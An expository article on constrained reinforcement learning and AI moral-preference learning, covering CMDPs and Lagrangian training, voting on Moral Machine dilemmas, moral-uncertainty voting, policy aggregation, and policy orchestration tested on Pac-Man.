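# Constrained reinforcement learning for teaching AI systems human moral preferences

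## How a learning agent is given goals and limits

Constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to pursue a goal while keeping some second quantity, such as the number of accidents it causes, within a limit. Engineers worked out much of the mathematics in the 1990s for problems such as delays and losses in queues. Researchers who want AI systems to respect human moral preferences have since become interested in it, because a moral rule often looks more like a limit than a goal. For example, staying off other people's lawns is a limit on how a courier does the job of delivering parcels.

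Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state (a courier robot at a certain corner, with a parcel for a certain door) and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, usually written π. A policy may be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or random, with a probability for each action in each state. Training gradually shifts the policy towards actions that have earned more reward.

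The agent's score is its discounted return, the sum of all the rewards in a run, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

J_R(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s is a state, a is an action, R is the reward, and E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1.

Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed in 2004 that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of one such number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly when this holds. If it always held, designers could teach an agent a moral limit by subtracting some reward for each violation, without a separate mechanism. But the right penalty is hard to choose. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem while training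 video-game characters, as they describe in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent ignores the rule if the penalty is too low and neglects the task if it is too high. Designers usually look for the right penalty by trial and error, retraining the agent after each guess.

### A reward to raise and a cost to keep down

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two things apart. Each unwanted behaviour gets its own cost function C_k, a second number that the agent receives alongside the reward, and the expected total J_Ck(π) adds up in the same way as the return. The designer then sets a threshold d_k, the most expected cost that the constraint allows. The problem is to

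maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Ck(π) ≤ d_k for every k.

A policy that meets every constraint is a feasible policy, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. Unlike a penalty, a constraint does not let extra reward make up for a breach, however large the reward or small the breach, and an agent already under the threshold gains nothing by lowering its cost further. There may be no feasible policy, in which case the problem the designer has set has no solution.

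The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), a book about controllers that must serve several objectives at once, such as short delays and high throughput. Routledge's contents list includes a chapter on a single-server queue but no chapter on ethics. Before the book, *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) developed the theory for discounted costs, and Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998) studied the Lagrangian approach, which most learning methods now use in some form.

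A CMDP limits expected cost, which is an average over runs, so a harmless run can offset a high-cost one. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also lists a stricter problem, in which the total cost must stay under the threshold with probability 1.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns each limit into a price. With a single constraint, the combined objective is

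L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is a price per unit of cost and never drops below zero. (With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and its own term.) The task is now to find the policy that makes L as large as possible when λ is always free to make it as small as possible. For a policy that breaks the constraint, the bracket is positive, and a rising λ drags L down without end. For a policy that meets it, the most damaging choice is λ = 0, or any λ at all if the cost sits exactly at the threshold, and L is then just the return. So only feasible policies can win, and among them the one with the highest return does.

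A training run approaches this in rounds:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on the combined reward R(s, a) − λ C(s, a). This is ordinary reinforcement learning, and any standard algorithm will do.
2. Run the new policy and estimate its expected cost J_C(π).
3. Replace λ by λ + η (J_C(π) − d), where η is a small step size, or by zero if that comes out negative. The multiplier rises when the policy has broken the constraint and falls when the cost has come in below the threshold.
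4. Start again with the new λ.

Training adjusts the penalty, so nobody has to guess it. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent restatement of the guarantee behind this approach. If at least one policy stays strictly below the threshold, the best value of the Lagrangian problem equals the best value of the constrained one, and the multiplier that achieves it is finite. The guarantee concerns only the value, and finding the policy that achieves it can be harder, as a very small example shows.

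### A shortcut through a private garden

Suppose a delivery agent can cut through a private garden, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or go round by the road, for a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. Its designer allows it to trespass on up to 10% of trips, so d = 0.1. Each trip is a single decision, so discounting doesn't apply.

Let p be the probability that the agent takes the shortcut. Its average reward is 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p, and its average cost is p. Trespassing more often always raises the reward, so the best feasible policy sets p at the cost limit of 0.1, for an average reward of 6.4. Of the two deterministic policies, always taking the shortcut exceeds the limit, and always going round gives a reward of only 6.

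Ordinary decision problems of this kind always have a deterministic solution, but CMDPs often do not. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains why with examples nearly as small as this one. Little randomness is needed, since a problem with n constraints has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. Szepesvári concedes that it is hard to persuade people to accept randomness where somebody must account for each decision. But if the policy must be deterministic, even checking whether a feasible one exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

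Now put a price on the garden. The combined objective is

L = 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.1) = 6 + 0.1λ + (4 − λ)p.

If λ is below 4, the last term grows with p and the agent does best to trespass on every trip. If λ is above 4, it does best never to trespass. At λ = 4, p drops out of the formula and every policy scores 6.4. This is the right value, but the agent has no reason to prefer the policy its designer wants over constant trespass or anything in between. No other fixed penalty brings the trespass rate closer to 10%.

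The 4 measures how much a slightly looser limit would be worth. Raising the threshold from 10% to 11% would lift the best average from 6.40 to 6.44, a gain of 0.04 for a 0.01 increase in the limit. But the 4 cannot replace the constraint, and the same problem arises outside the garden example. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as it can in another place. Most weightings of the three rewards send the agent to one favourite spot for as long as the rules of movement allow, and the one weighting that does not makes all policies equally good. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows that a wider class of problems, which includes CMDPs, cannot in general be expressed by a single unchanging reward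 function. That counts against a simple reading of Sutton's hypothesis, at least for goals with limits.

In the garden example, suppose η = 1, λ starts at 0, and the agent finds its best response in every round, choosing the road when there is a tie. For the first five rounds it trespasses on every trip, and each round exceeds the threshold by 0.9, so λ climbs to 4.5. The agent then switches to the road. Its cost is now 0.1 under the threshold, so λ falls by 0.1 a round until it reaches 3.9. One round of trespassing raises λ to 4.8, nine rounds on the road bring it back to 3.9, and the cycle repeats. Over each cycle the agent trespasses 10% of the time and earns 6.4 on average, as it should. But stopping the training at any round produces an agent that either always trespasses or never does.

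Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The sequence of policies meets the limits in the long run and comes close to the best reward, but every individual policy in it may be poor. They propose to keep updating the multiplier after training and to give the agent its current value as part of the state, so that it records how far the agent has exceeded its limits. In the garden example, with an update after every trip, the agent would trespass on one delivery, go round on the next nine, and then repeat the cycle.

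Larger systems swing in the same way. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, warn that with this type of method, policies may break the constraint during training, and only the policy the method converges to should satisfy it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the swings to the multiplier's update rule, which adds up past violations and so makes the multiplier react late and then overshoot. They added two terms from control engineering, one for the size of the present violation and one for its trend, which damped the swings and cut violations on simulated robot tasks. This fix may reduce reward. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reports a comparison in which it removed the oscillation but left the policy far from the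 best, while two newer methods came close to the constrained optimum with their final policies, not just with the average over training.

Szepesvári attributes part of the problem to how fast the policy and the multiplier are updated relative to each other. In a simulation with one state and two actions, only the slowly updated quantity settled, so the policy should be updated slowly and the multiplier quickly. Nearly all the comparable learning papers did the reverse. The question is still open, and researchers are still proposing new methods. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) observe that, for a fixed policy, the exact best multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as cost crosses the threshold, and they replace the jump with a smooth response.

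Total bans avoid most of this problem. *ReLOAD* (2023), a paper on the same oscillations, points out that they occur at intermediate thresholds. If the garden threshold is zero, λ can never fall. Once λ passes 4, the agent stays on the road for good, and a fixed penalty of 5 would have worked just as well. Constrained methods are therefore useful mainly where some amount of the unwanted behaviour is acceptable.

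### Where the limit comes from

All of this assumes a cost function and a threshold, which somebody has to supply. Two techniques for learning from people come up repeatedly in the proposals.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner watches demonstrations, which are recorded runs of behaviour, and infers the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue, instead of being given one. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which the learner knows everything about the environment except the reward, which it assumes is a weighted sum of features, such as metres walked or lawns crossed. It measures how much of each feature appears in the demonstrations, with later steps discounted, and looks for weights under which the best policy would produce similar amounts. Only rarely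 does a single set of weights fit. If demonstrators always take the road past the garden, any penalty of 4 or more explains their behaviour, and 4,000 explains it as well as 5. If they trespass on one trip in ten, the only penalty that fits a perfect maximiser is exactly 4, which makes the two routes equally good. That penalty would fit any other rate of trespassing equally well, so the inferred reward doesn't preserve the permitted rate.

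Pairwise comparisons take less effort from people. A respondent sees two options, say a courier who crosses an empty garden and one who arrives ten minutes late, and picks the better one. A statistical model uses many such choices to give each option a score. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point for A gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. If the model computes scores from features of the options, it can also rank pairs that nobody was asked about. The scores are purely relative, however, so comparisons of this kind can show that people think trespassing is worse than being late, but no number of them can show whether either is forbidden or what threshold to set.

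A moral limit can thus come from votes, demonstrations, a designer's written specification, a ranking of objectives or a set of logical rules. Reinforcement learning plays a different part in each. Noothigattu and another group of co-authors built a voting system for the dilemmas of self-driving cars that learns from pairwise comparisons and uses no reinforcement learning. Policy orchestration uses IRL to learn the limits from demonstrations, which were synthetic in its Pac-Man experiment, and ordinary reinforcement learning to pursue the reward. Roy and colleagues have the designer state how often a behaviour may occur and train the agent with the Lagrangian method, though they study video-game characters, not ethics. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) trains a delivery agent that must cross a bridge without pushing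 anyone off it and must rescue people who fall in the water. The agent learns to deliver and to rescue through reinforcement learning, while its duties follow from logical rules that it acquires through corrections from a "moral judge". Of these four works, only the one on video games solves a CMDP.

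## Taking moral preferences from votes

One way to give an AI system moral preferences is to ask a very large number of people and combine their answers. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) did this for self-driving cars that have lost their brakes and must hit one group or another. Their system doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it shows in detail what voting can contribute, and later researchers have built voting into reinforcement learning agents.

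### The case for voting

The argument starts from a gap. Nobody has a formal specification of the correct ethical principles, and philosophers have argued about them for centuries. Dwork and colleagues, writing about fairness in machine learning, had conceded that engineers without such principles must fall back on an approximation that society agrees on. But if ethicists cannot agree, society is unlikely to. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that agreement isn't needed, because a voting rule can turn conflicting opinions into a decision, as it does in any election. They also quote a hope of Conitzer and colleagues that the combined judgement may be morally better than any one person's, since individual mistakes wash out. (Mistakes that most people share do not, which is one objection to relying on public opinion.)

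They cite another position paper, in which Greene and colleagues argue that ethical principles are too complex to be written simply as constraints on what a group may choose. If they are right, a constrained method's cost function and threshold can capture only part of morality, and a model of people's preferences might capture more.

### From comparisons to a decision

The system works in four steps.

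1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. Each outcome is a list x of features, such as how many children it would kill and whether they were crossing legally.
2. For each voter, the system fits a Thurstone–Mosteller model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model with normally distributed noise. The voter's utility for x is βᵀx plus noise, where β holds one weight per feature and βᵀx is the weighted sum. The noise has variance ½ for each outcome, so the difference between two outcomes has variance 1, and the voter picks x over z with probability Φ(βᵀ(x − z)). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution: a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%. The fitted β is the one that makes the voter's actual choices most probable.
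3. The system averages all the voters' β vectors into one, β̄. A car has a split second to decide and cannot consult a million models.
4. When a dilemma arises, the system computes β̄ᵀx for each available option and picks the highest.

Different voting rules often produce different winners from the same ballots. Plurality counts only first places, while the Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice between such rules makes no difference in their setting.

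The proof uses a relation called swap-dominance. Every ranking that the averaged model could produce is treated as a ballot, weighted by its probability. Option a swap-dominates option b if each ballot with a above b weighs at least as much as the same ballot with the two exchanged. For example, a > c > b must weigh at least as much as b > c > a. In a Thurstone–Mosteller model, the noise has the same distribution for every option, so the option with the higher mean utility always swap-dominates the other.

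Suppose a voting rule treats all voters alike (anonymous), treats all options alike (neutral), and is such that moving an option up a ballot never hurts it (monotonic). Suppose also that it elects b but not a, although a swap-dominates b. On the surplus ballots that favour a, we move b up to just below a, and then move a down to where b used to be. By monotonicity, b still wins and a still loses. But the ballots are now the original ones with a and b exchanged, so a neutral rule must elect a, which is a contradiction. Every such rule therefore elects the option with the highest mean utility, possibly in a tie.

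A second theorem concerns stability, which means that deleting losing options doesn't change the winner. Under the Borda count, deleting losers can change the winner. Suppose half the voters rank five options x > u > v > y > w and the other half rank them y > w > x > u > v. Option x wins with an average of 3 points to 2.5 for y, but if u and v are deleted, y wins. The theorem shows that ballots from a Thurstone–Mosteller model never produce such reversals under the Borda count or under the Copeland rule, which counts wins in head-to-head contests.

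Both theorems are less reassuring than they sound, because they describe an election using ballots from the averaged model, after step 3 has already replaced millions of people with one set of weights. Voting rules disagree when a population contains factions, which a single Thurstone–Mosteller model does not have. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters with a mixture of models instead, but their theorems would not cover that case.

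### The data and what the accuracy figures measure

The votes came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors 13 dilemmas per session. The dataset holds 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 voters. Each outcome has 23 features: counts of 20 types of character (such as a pregnant woman, a female doctor or a dog), the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

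To test step 2, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters with known weights. With 20 voters, 10 features and 5 options per dilemma, voting with the fitted models gave the same winner as voting with the true weights in 84.3% of cases after 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, these figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. The real dataset is harder because it has 23 features and only about 14 comparisons per voter.

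They could test only step 3 on the real data. They drew rankings at random from the individual voters' fitted models, applied the Borda count, and checked whether the averaged model gave the same winner. It did in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. These figures measure how closely the averaged model matches the fitted models, not real votes. Nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on a new dilemma, so badly fitted models could score just as well.

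Predicting people's actual answers is much harder. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted models to about 15 million Moral Machine decisions and tested them on answers not used in the fitting. A model that adds up weights for the characters, swerving and illegal crossing predicted 75.6% of choices, and a neural network predicted 76.8%. Even a lookup table of people's answers to each dilemma, tested on those same answers, reached only 80.4%, because people facing the same dilemma choose differently.

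The additive model's worst errors are relevant to moral limits. In some dilemmas, the car could stay in its lane and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. The model's penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing added up to more than the difference in value between the person and the animal, so it predicted that most people would sacrifice the person. In one such case, it predicted that about 70% would, but only about 30% of the 2,541 respondents did. Agrawal and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate term for saving humans over animals. The voting system's weighted sum could make the same kind of mistake, since enough small considerations can outweigh a large one.

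### When the average overrules the majority

Averaging the weights can also reverse a vote. For example, suppose three voters choose between two options that differ by 1 on a single feature. Two have β = 1, so each picks the first option with probability Φ(1), about 84%. The third has β = −2.5 and picks it less than 1% of the time. On average, the first option gets about 56% of the vote. But the mean weight is (1 + 1 − 2.5)/3, or about −0.17, so the system picks the second option.

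The size of β is a poor measure of how much a voter cares, so the third voter's large weight is a weak reason to accept this result. In this model, a large β means that a voter answers consistently, and beyond a certain point, increasing β barely changes the answers. If the third voter's weight were −5 instead of −2.5, the average vote would fall only from 56.3% to 56.1%, while the mean weight would drop to −1. The mean weight therefore depends heavily on a quantity that is hard to estimate from the votes. The problem is worse with 14 answers and 23 weights, because some set of weights will usually predict all of a voter's answers correctly. Making those weights larger then always improves the fit, so their size depends on where the fitting procedure stops. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few, and point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who assumed that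 all voters' weights come from a common distribution and predicted choices more accurately.

The 98.2% figure suggests that such reversals are rare on the Moral Machine data, at least among the fitted models. The alternatives also have faults. One alternative is to pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single model. In the three-voter example, this gives the first option a small positive lead, matching its 56% of the vote. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that pooled models of this kind, with a separate utility for each option, always respond in the right direction when someone adds a comparison. But they can override majorities too. Suppose people compare each pair of three options 100 times. Option A beats B by 51 to 49 and beats C by 51 to 49, while B beats C by 99 to 1. A wins both its contests, yet a pooled Bradley–Terry model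 ranks B first because B has 148 total wins and A has 102.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, review a more troubling result, that a pooled model which must compute utilities as a weighted sum of features can rank one option above another when every voter prefers the other. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that replacing the weighted sum with a polynomial of any fixed degree doesn't remove the problem, which can arise with only three voters. Averaging separate models avoids it, because if every voter's weights favour an option, the mean weights do too. The method of Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues therefore follows the unanimous preferences of its fitted voters but not always those of the majority, while pooling can violate both.

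### Choosing within limits

Noothigattu and colleagues use the vote only after all technical ways of avoiding the dilemma have failed and any legal constraints have failed to settle it. Engineers and lawmakers set the limits, and the vote picks the least bad of the remaining options. The vote could not set a limit itself because its scores are relative, so some option always ranks highest, even if all of them are terrible.

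They regard this as an advantage. Designers could add ethical or legal principles one at a time, even if the principles do not cover every case, because the vote would decide the rest. In CMDP terms, the principles would define which policies are feasible, and the vote would help choose among them. The main problem they leave open is how to write such principles. Some of them have also used the approach, with better-informed voters, to distribute donated food.

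### Votes inside a learning agent

The car's dilemma ends once it chooses, but a reinforcement learner acts many times. An action that is harmless in itself can lead to a dilemma later, so a vote on immediate outcomes isn't enough.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built agents that take a vote at every step, with ethical theories rather than people as the voters. Each theory has a credence, which is the designer's degree of belief in it, and the credences add up to 1. Designers might take the credences from a survey of the people affected, so that public opinion would influence the vote. Ecoffet and Lehman keep the credences fixed, while *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines how they might vary with circumstances.

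Each theory i has a reward-like function that scores actions. From these scores the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the expected discounted total of theory i's scores if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy that the votes produce. Q_i uses this policy because no single theory determines the agent's later actions. In one test environment, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save others. On a utilitarian view, the lie is worthwhile only if the push follows, so the lie's value must depend on whether later votes would allow the push.

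The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each one's scores by its credence, add the results and train the agent on the total. But the theories' scores have no common scale. A theory that forbids causing harm could score a violation as −1 or −10 without changing any of its preferences, and Ecoffet and Lehman found that the choice strongly affected what the agent did. They tried two voting methods that don't depend on the scale of the scores.

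In Nash voting, a separate learning agent represents each theory and has a fixed budget to spend on votes for and against actions. The agents train against each other, ideally until none can gain by changing only its own votes. When there was only one decision to make, each agent learned to spend its whole budget on the action its theory ranked highest. The theory with the higher credence then determined the choice, however little was at stake under that theory, and no compromise was possible. Training was also often unstable.

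Variance voting removes the strategy. It measures each theory's values from their average and divides them by their typical spread, and the agent picks the action with the highest total,

Σ_i q_i (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i.

Here q_i is the credence, μ_i(s) is the theory's average value across the actions available in state s, and σ_i² is the variance of its values across actions, averaged over the states the agent encounters.

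#### Three trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. Of the two theories, utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while a form of deontology counts only harm the agent causes. The calculations below use Ecoffet and Lehman's scores but reduce each problem to a single decision.

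In the first version, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian scores are −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological scores are −4, −1 and 0. If X is always 5, the two theories' scores have the same spread, and variance voting diverts the trolley whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%. Diverting is a reasonable second choice under both theories, but Nash voting almost never chose diverting in the experiment.

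In the classic version, the options are to divert the trolley towards one person, which scores −1 under both theories, or to do nothing, which scores −X under utilitarianism and 0 under the other theory. If X is drawn evenly between 1 and 10, as it was in training, diverting wins when the credence in utilitarianism is above about 84% for X = 2, but above only about 37% for X = 10. This sensitivity to stakes, which Nash voting lacked in a single decision, exists because σ is an average over many situations. If X were always the same, dividing by σ would cancel the stakes out, and the theory with more than half the credence would always win.

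The third version adds a "doomsday" action that neither theory would choose, scored −300 by utilitarianism and −10 by the other theory. With X fixed at 5, adding this action raises the utilitarian credence needed to divert the trolley from 50% to about 89%. The −300 stretches the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one victim and five almost disappears. The experiment showed the same effect, and Nash voting was immune to it. But by Arrow's theorem, a deterministic voting rule that always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must be a dictatorship.

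An agent would escape Arrow's theorem if it drew a moral theory at random at each step, with probability equal to the theory's credence, but Ecoffet and Lehman reject this approach. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favoured shutting down the internet for good, the agent would have about a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 draws.

These demonstrations use toy problems, handwritten scores and one training run for each variant, but they do show what voting adds to a reinforcement learner. Once the spreads σ_i settle, variance voting is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed weighted sum of the theories' scores, so it penalizes harm without setting a limit on it. In the classic trolley problem, an agent with 60% credence in the theory that forbids causing harm will still divert the trolley onto a bystander when there are ten people on the main track.

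### Voting on whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) has people vote on policies instead of actions. Each person has a reward function, which IRL might supply, and ranks every policy by the return it would earn under that function. Any standard voting rule could then combine the rankings if the policies could be listed, but there are far too many. An environment with 243 states and 6 actions has 6²⁴³ deterministic policies, a number with 190 digits.

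A policy can be ranked by measuring volume instead of counting the policies below it. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, and these frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, called a polytope. A person's return from a policy is the sum of its coordinates weighted by that person's rewards, so the policies they like less than a given one lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope. The policy's rank is the fraction of the volume on that side. Multiplying a person's rewards by ten doesn't change the rank, because the cut stays in the same place.

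The delivery agent from the previous section makes this concrete. Its policy is a single number p, the share of trips on which it cuts through the garden, so the polytope is just a line from 0 to 1. Suppose two residents want p as low as possible and a third, who is waiting for parcels, wants it as high as possible. The rules that Alamdari and colleagues adapt give very different answers:

- The Borda count adds up the three ranks. Each objector gives a policy the score 1 − p and the third resident gives it p, for a total of 2 − p, so the agent never trespasses.
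- The proportional veto core lets any share of the voters rule out the same share of the policies. The objectors rule out every p above a third and the third resident rules out every p below it, so the agent trespasses on a third of its trips.
- Max-quantile fairness makes the lowest of the three ranks as high as possible, so the agent trespasses on half its trips.

The rules gave the same result in the earlier theorem because averaging had already removed the disagreement. When the disagreement remains, the choice of rule matters a great deal. Unlike the relative scores from the Moral Machine, these votes produce a rate of behaviour, which a designer could in principle adopt as a threshold. The designer would have to defend both the choice of rule and the description of the environment. For example, if there are two equally good roads round the garden, listing them as separate actions lowers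 the trespass rate under max-quantile fairness from 50% to 29%, although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the Borda count, whose result can change when someone adds near-copies of an option.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that every person ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of the volume, however many people there are and however much they disagree. No better guarantee holds in general. Max-quantile fairness means choosing the best such policy for the case at hand, which can be done efficiently given a way to measure volumes. Plurality is much harder to compute, because even finding a policy that comes close to the most first-place votes is NP-hard. How hard the Borda count is to compute remained an open question.

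Their experiment was about warehouse inspections rather than ethics. An agent could check one of five warehouses at a time to prevent incidents, and five people each cared about a different warehouse, with penalties on different scales. Maximising the sum of the rewards almost ignored one of the five people. On the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well, this policy scored 0.44, while the Borda count scored 0.02 and max-quantile fairness slightly less. With ten people who cared about overlapping sets of warehouses, the gaps were smaller, but max-quantile fairness still gave the most equal result. Each rule took under ten minutes to compute. The method needs a complete model of the environment, and Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states and actions will require better algorithms.

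## Learning limits from demonstrations and choosing between two policies

Before people can vote on outcomes, someone has to describe the outcomes to them, but people often respect limits that they would struggle to put into words. An experienced courier knows which gardens are all right to cut through, and a newcomer can learn this by following along for a week. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that similarly learns its limits from demonstrations. Most of this team worked at IBM Research, and only Noothigattu also worked on the voting system. The team's 2018 preprint describes the same experiment in more detail.

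### The case for two policies

A limit may come from a law, a company guideline, a religious rule or ordinary good manners. Noothigattu and colleagues assume that nobody gives the agent the rule. The agent instead learns two policies, using the ordinary reward it gets by acting and recordings of others who respect the limit. The policy π_R pursues the ordinary reward and ignores the limit, while π_C reproduces the restraint in the demonstrations. An orchestrator decides at each step which policy acts.

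Noothigattu and colleagues give several reasons not to use π_C all the time, even though that would seem safer. People who are good at showing what to avoid may be mediocre at the task itself. They may not have demonstrated every part of it, because some parts are dangerous and others are too dull to be worth the expense. The agent might also find ways to combine restraint with efficiency that no demonstrator thought of.

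Their last reason for using two policies is transparency, because an observer can see at any moment which one is in control. If a courier robot switched to π_C beside a garden and back to π_R on the main road, a log would show both switches. Noothigattu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system by Wu and Lin, which also learned ethical behaviour from demonstrations but built it into a single policy, so nobody could tell which motive was behind an action. Laroche and Féraud had built a selector for several policies, but it chose one for a whole episode and ignored the agent's state.

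### Training the two policies

The agent learns π_R by Q-learning, a standard method. It estimates Q(s, a), the discounted total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the next delivery. After each step, it compares this estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted value of its best estimate for the next state. If the original estimate was 50, the reward was 10, the best estimate for the next state is 60 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the new estimate is 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64. The original estimate was 14 too low, so the agent raises the weights of the features that were present in proportion to that error.

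Training the other policy takes two stages. IRL first turns the demonstrations into a reward function R_C, again a weighted sum of features. The algorithm, published by Abbeel and Ng in 2004, produces several candidate sets of weights, and the designer picks one after looking at the behaviour each leads to. Ordinary reinforcement learning on R_C then yields π_C.

R_C differs from a CMDP cost function in two ways. It can include rewards for doing the task as well as penalties for breaking the rule, because the demonstrators were doing the task and following the rule at the same time. It also comes without a threshold.

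### How the orchestrator chooses

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options, sees the reward for that option only, and can use information about the situation. The options are usually single actions, but here they are the two policies. At each step of training, the orchestrator does the following:

1. It describes the current state by a short list of numbers, the context.
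2. For each policy, it draws a set of weights at random from those it still considers plausible, and uses them to predict the reward from the context.
3. It lets the policy with the higher prediction choose the action.
4. It observes the result and updates its beliefs about the policy that acted.

Drawing the weights at random is called Thompson sampling, and it makes the orchestrator explore less as it learns more. Suppose the predictions are 6 for π_R and 5 for π_C, each with a standard deviation of 3. π_C then has the higher sampled prediction about 41% of the time, so the orchestrator keeps testing it. Once the standard deviations have shrunk to 0.3, this happens less than 1% of the time.

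The reward that the orchestrator receives in step 4 is

r = κ [R_C(s, a) + γ V_C(s′)] + (1 − κ) [R(s, a) + γ V_R(s′)].

Here s′ is the next state. V_C(s′) is the discounted total of R_C that π_C would collect from there on, and V_R(s′) is the total of the ordinary reward that π_R would collect. The trade-off weight κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance. At 0 the orchestrator should always use π_R, and at 1 always π_C. (Noothigattu and colleagues write this weight as λ, but unlike the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, it never changes during training.)

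The formula includes the two V terms because a standard bandit treats each choice as a separate event. That is reasonable for choosing which advertisement to show the next visitor, but when a courier turns into a dead end, most of the loss comes after that step. Since V_R is lower in a dead end, the formula counts the loss as soon as the courier makes the turn.

This accounting is flawed, however, because V_C is calculated as if π_C will be in control from the next step on, and V_R as if π_R will, although the orchestrator may switch between them at any time. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents avoid this problem because they value each action according to the policy that the votes will actually produce.

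### Combining policies, rewards or recordings

Noothigattu and colleagues point out that a designer could combine the goal and the limit earlier in the process.

Combining at the reward stage means adding R_C to the ordinary reward, with weights κ and 1 − κ, and training one policy on the total. In principle this should work at least as well as an orchestrator that switches between π_R and π_C according to the state. The switching rule is itself a policy, so a perfect learner could find it, or something better, by training on the combined reward. The orchestrator can only take actions that π_R or π_C would take. If π_R cuts through the garden and π_C goes round by the road, the orchestrator will never take a public footpath that is second-best by both measures.

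Combining at the data stage means using π_R to record reward-seeking behaviour, mixing these recordings with the original demonstrations, and running IRL on the combined data. The garden example suggests a problem with this, because a reward inferred from mixed behaviour does not preserve the proportions of the mixture.

Noothigattu and colleagues combine at the policy stage for transparency, not because the alternatives scored worse in a comparison. This also makes κ easier to change, since only the orchestrator has to be retrained, whereas combining at the reward stage requires a new policy for each κ.

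### Pac-Man and the hidden rule

They tested the method on a version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with two ghosts and 97 dots, earning 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and losing 1 point per step. Touching a ghost ends the game and costs 500 points. But eating one of the maze's two capsules makes the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and the player can eat them for 200 points each.

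The hidden rule was not to eat ghosts. This conflicts with the reward, since a good player hunts them. Each ghost can be eaten at most twice, so hunting is worth up to 800 points. Noothigattu and colleagues calculate that the highest possible score is 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts.

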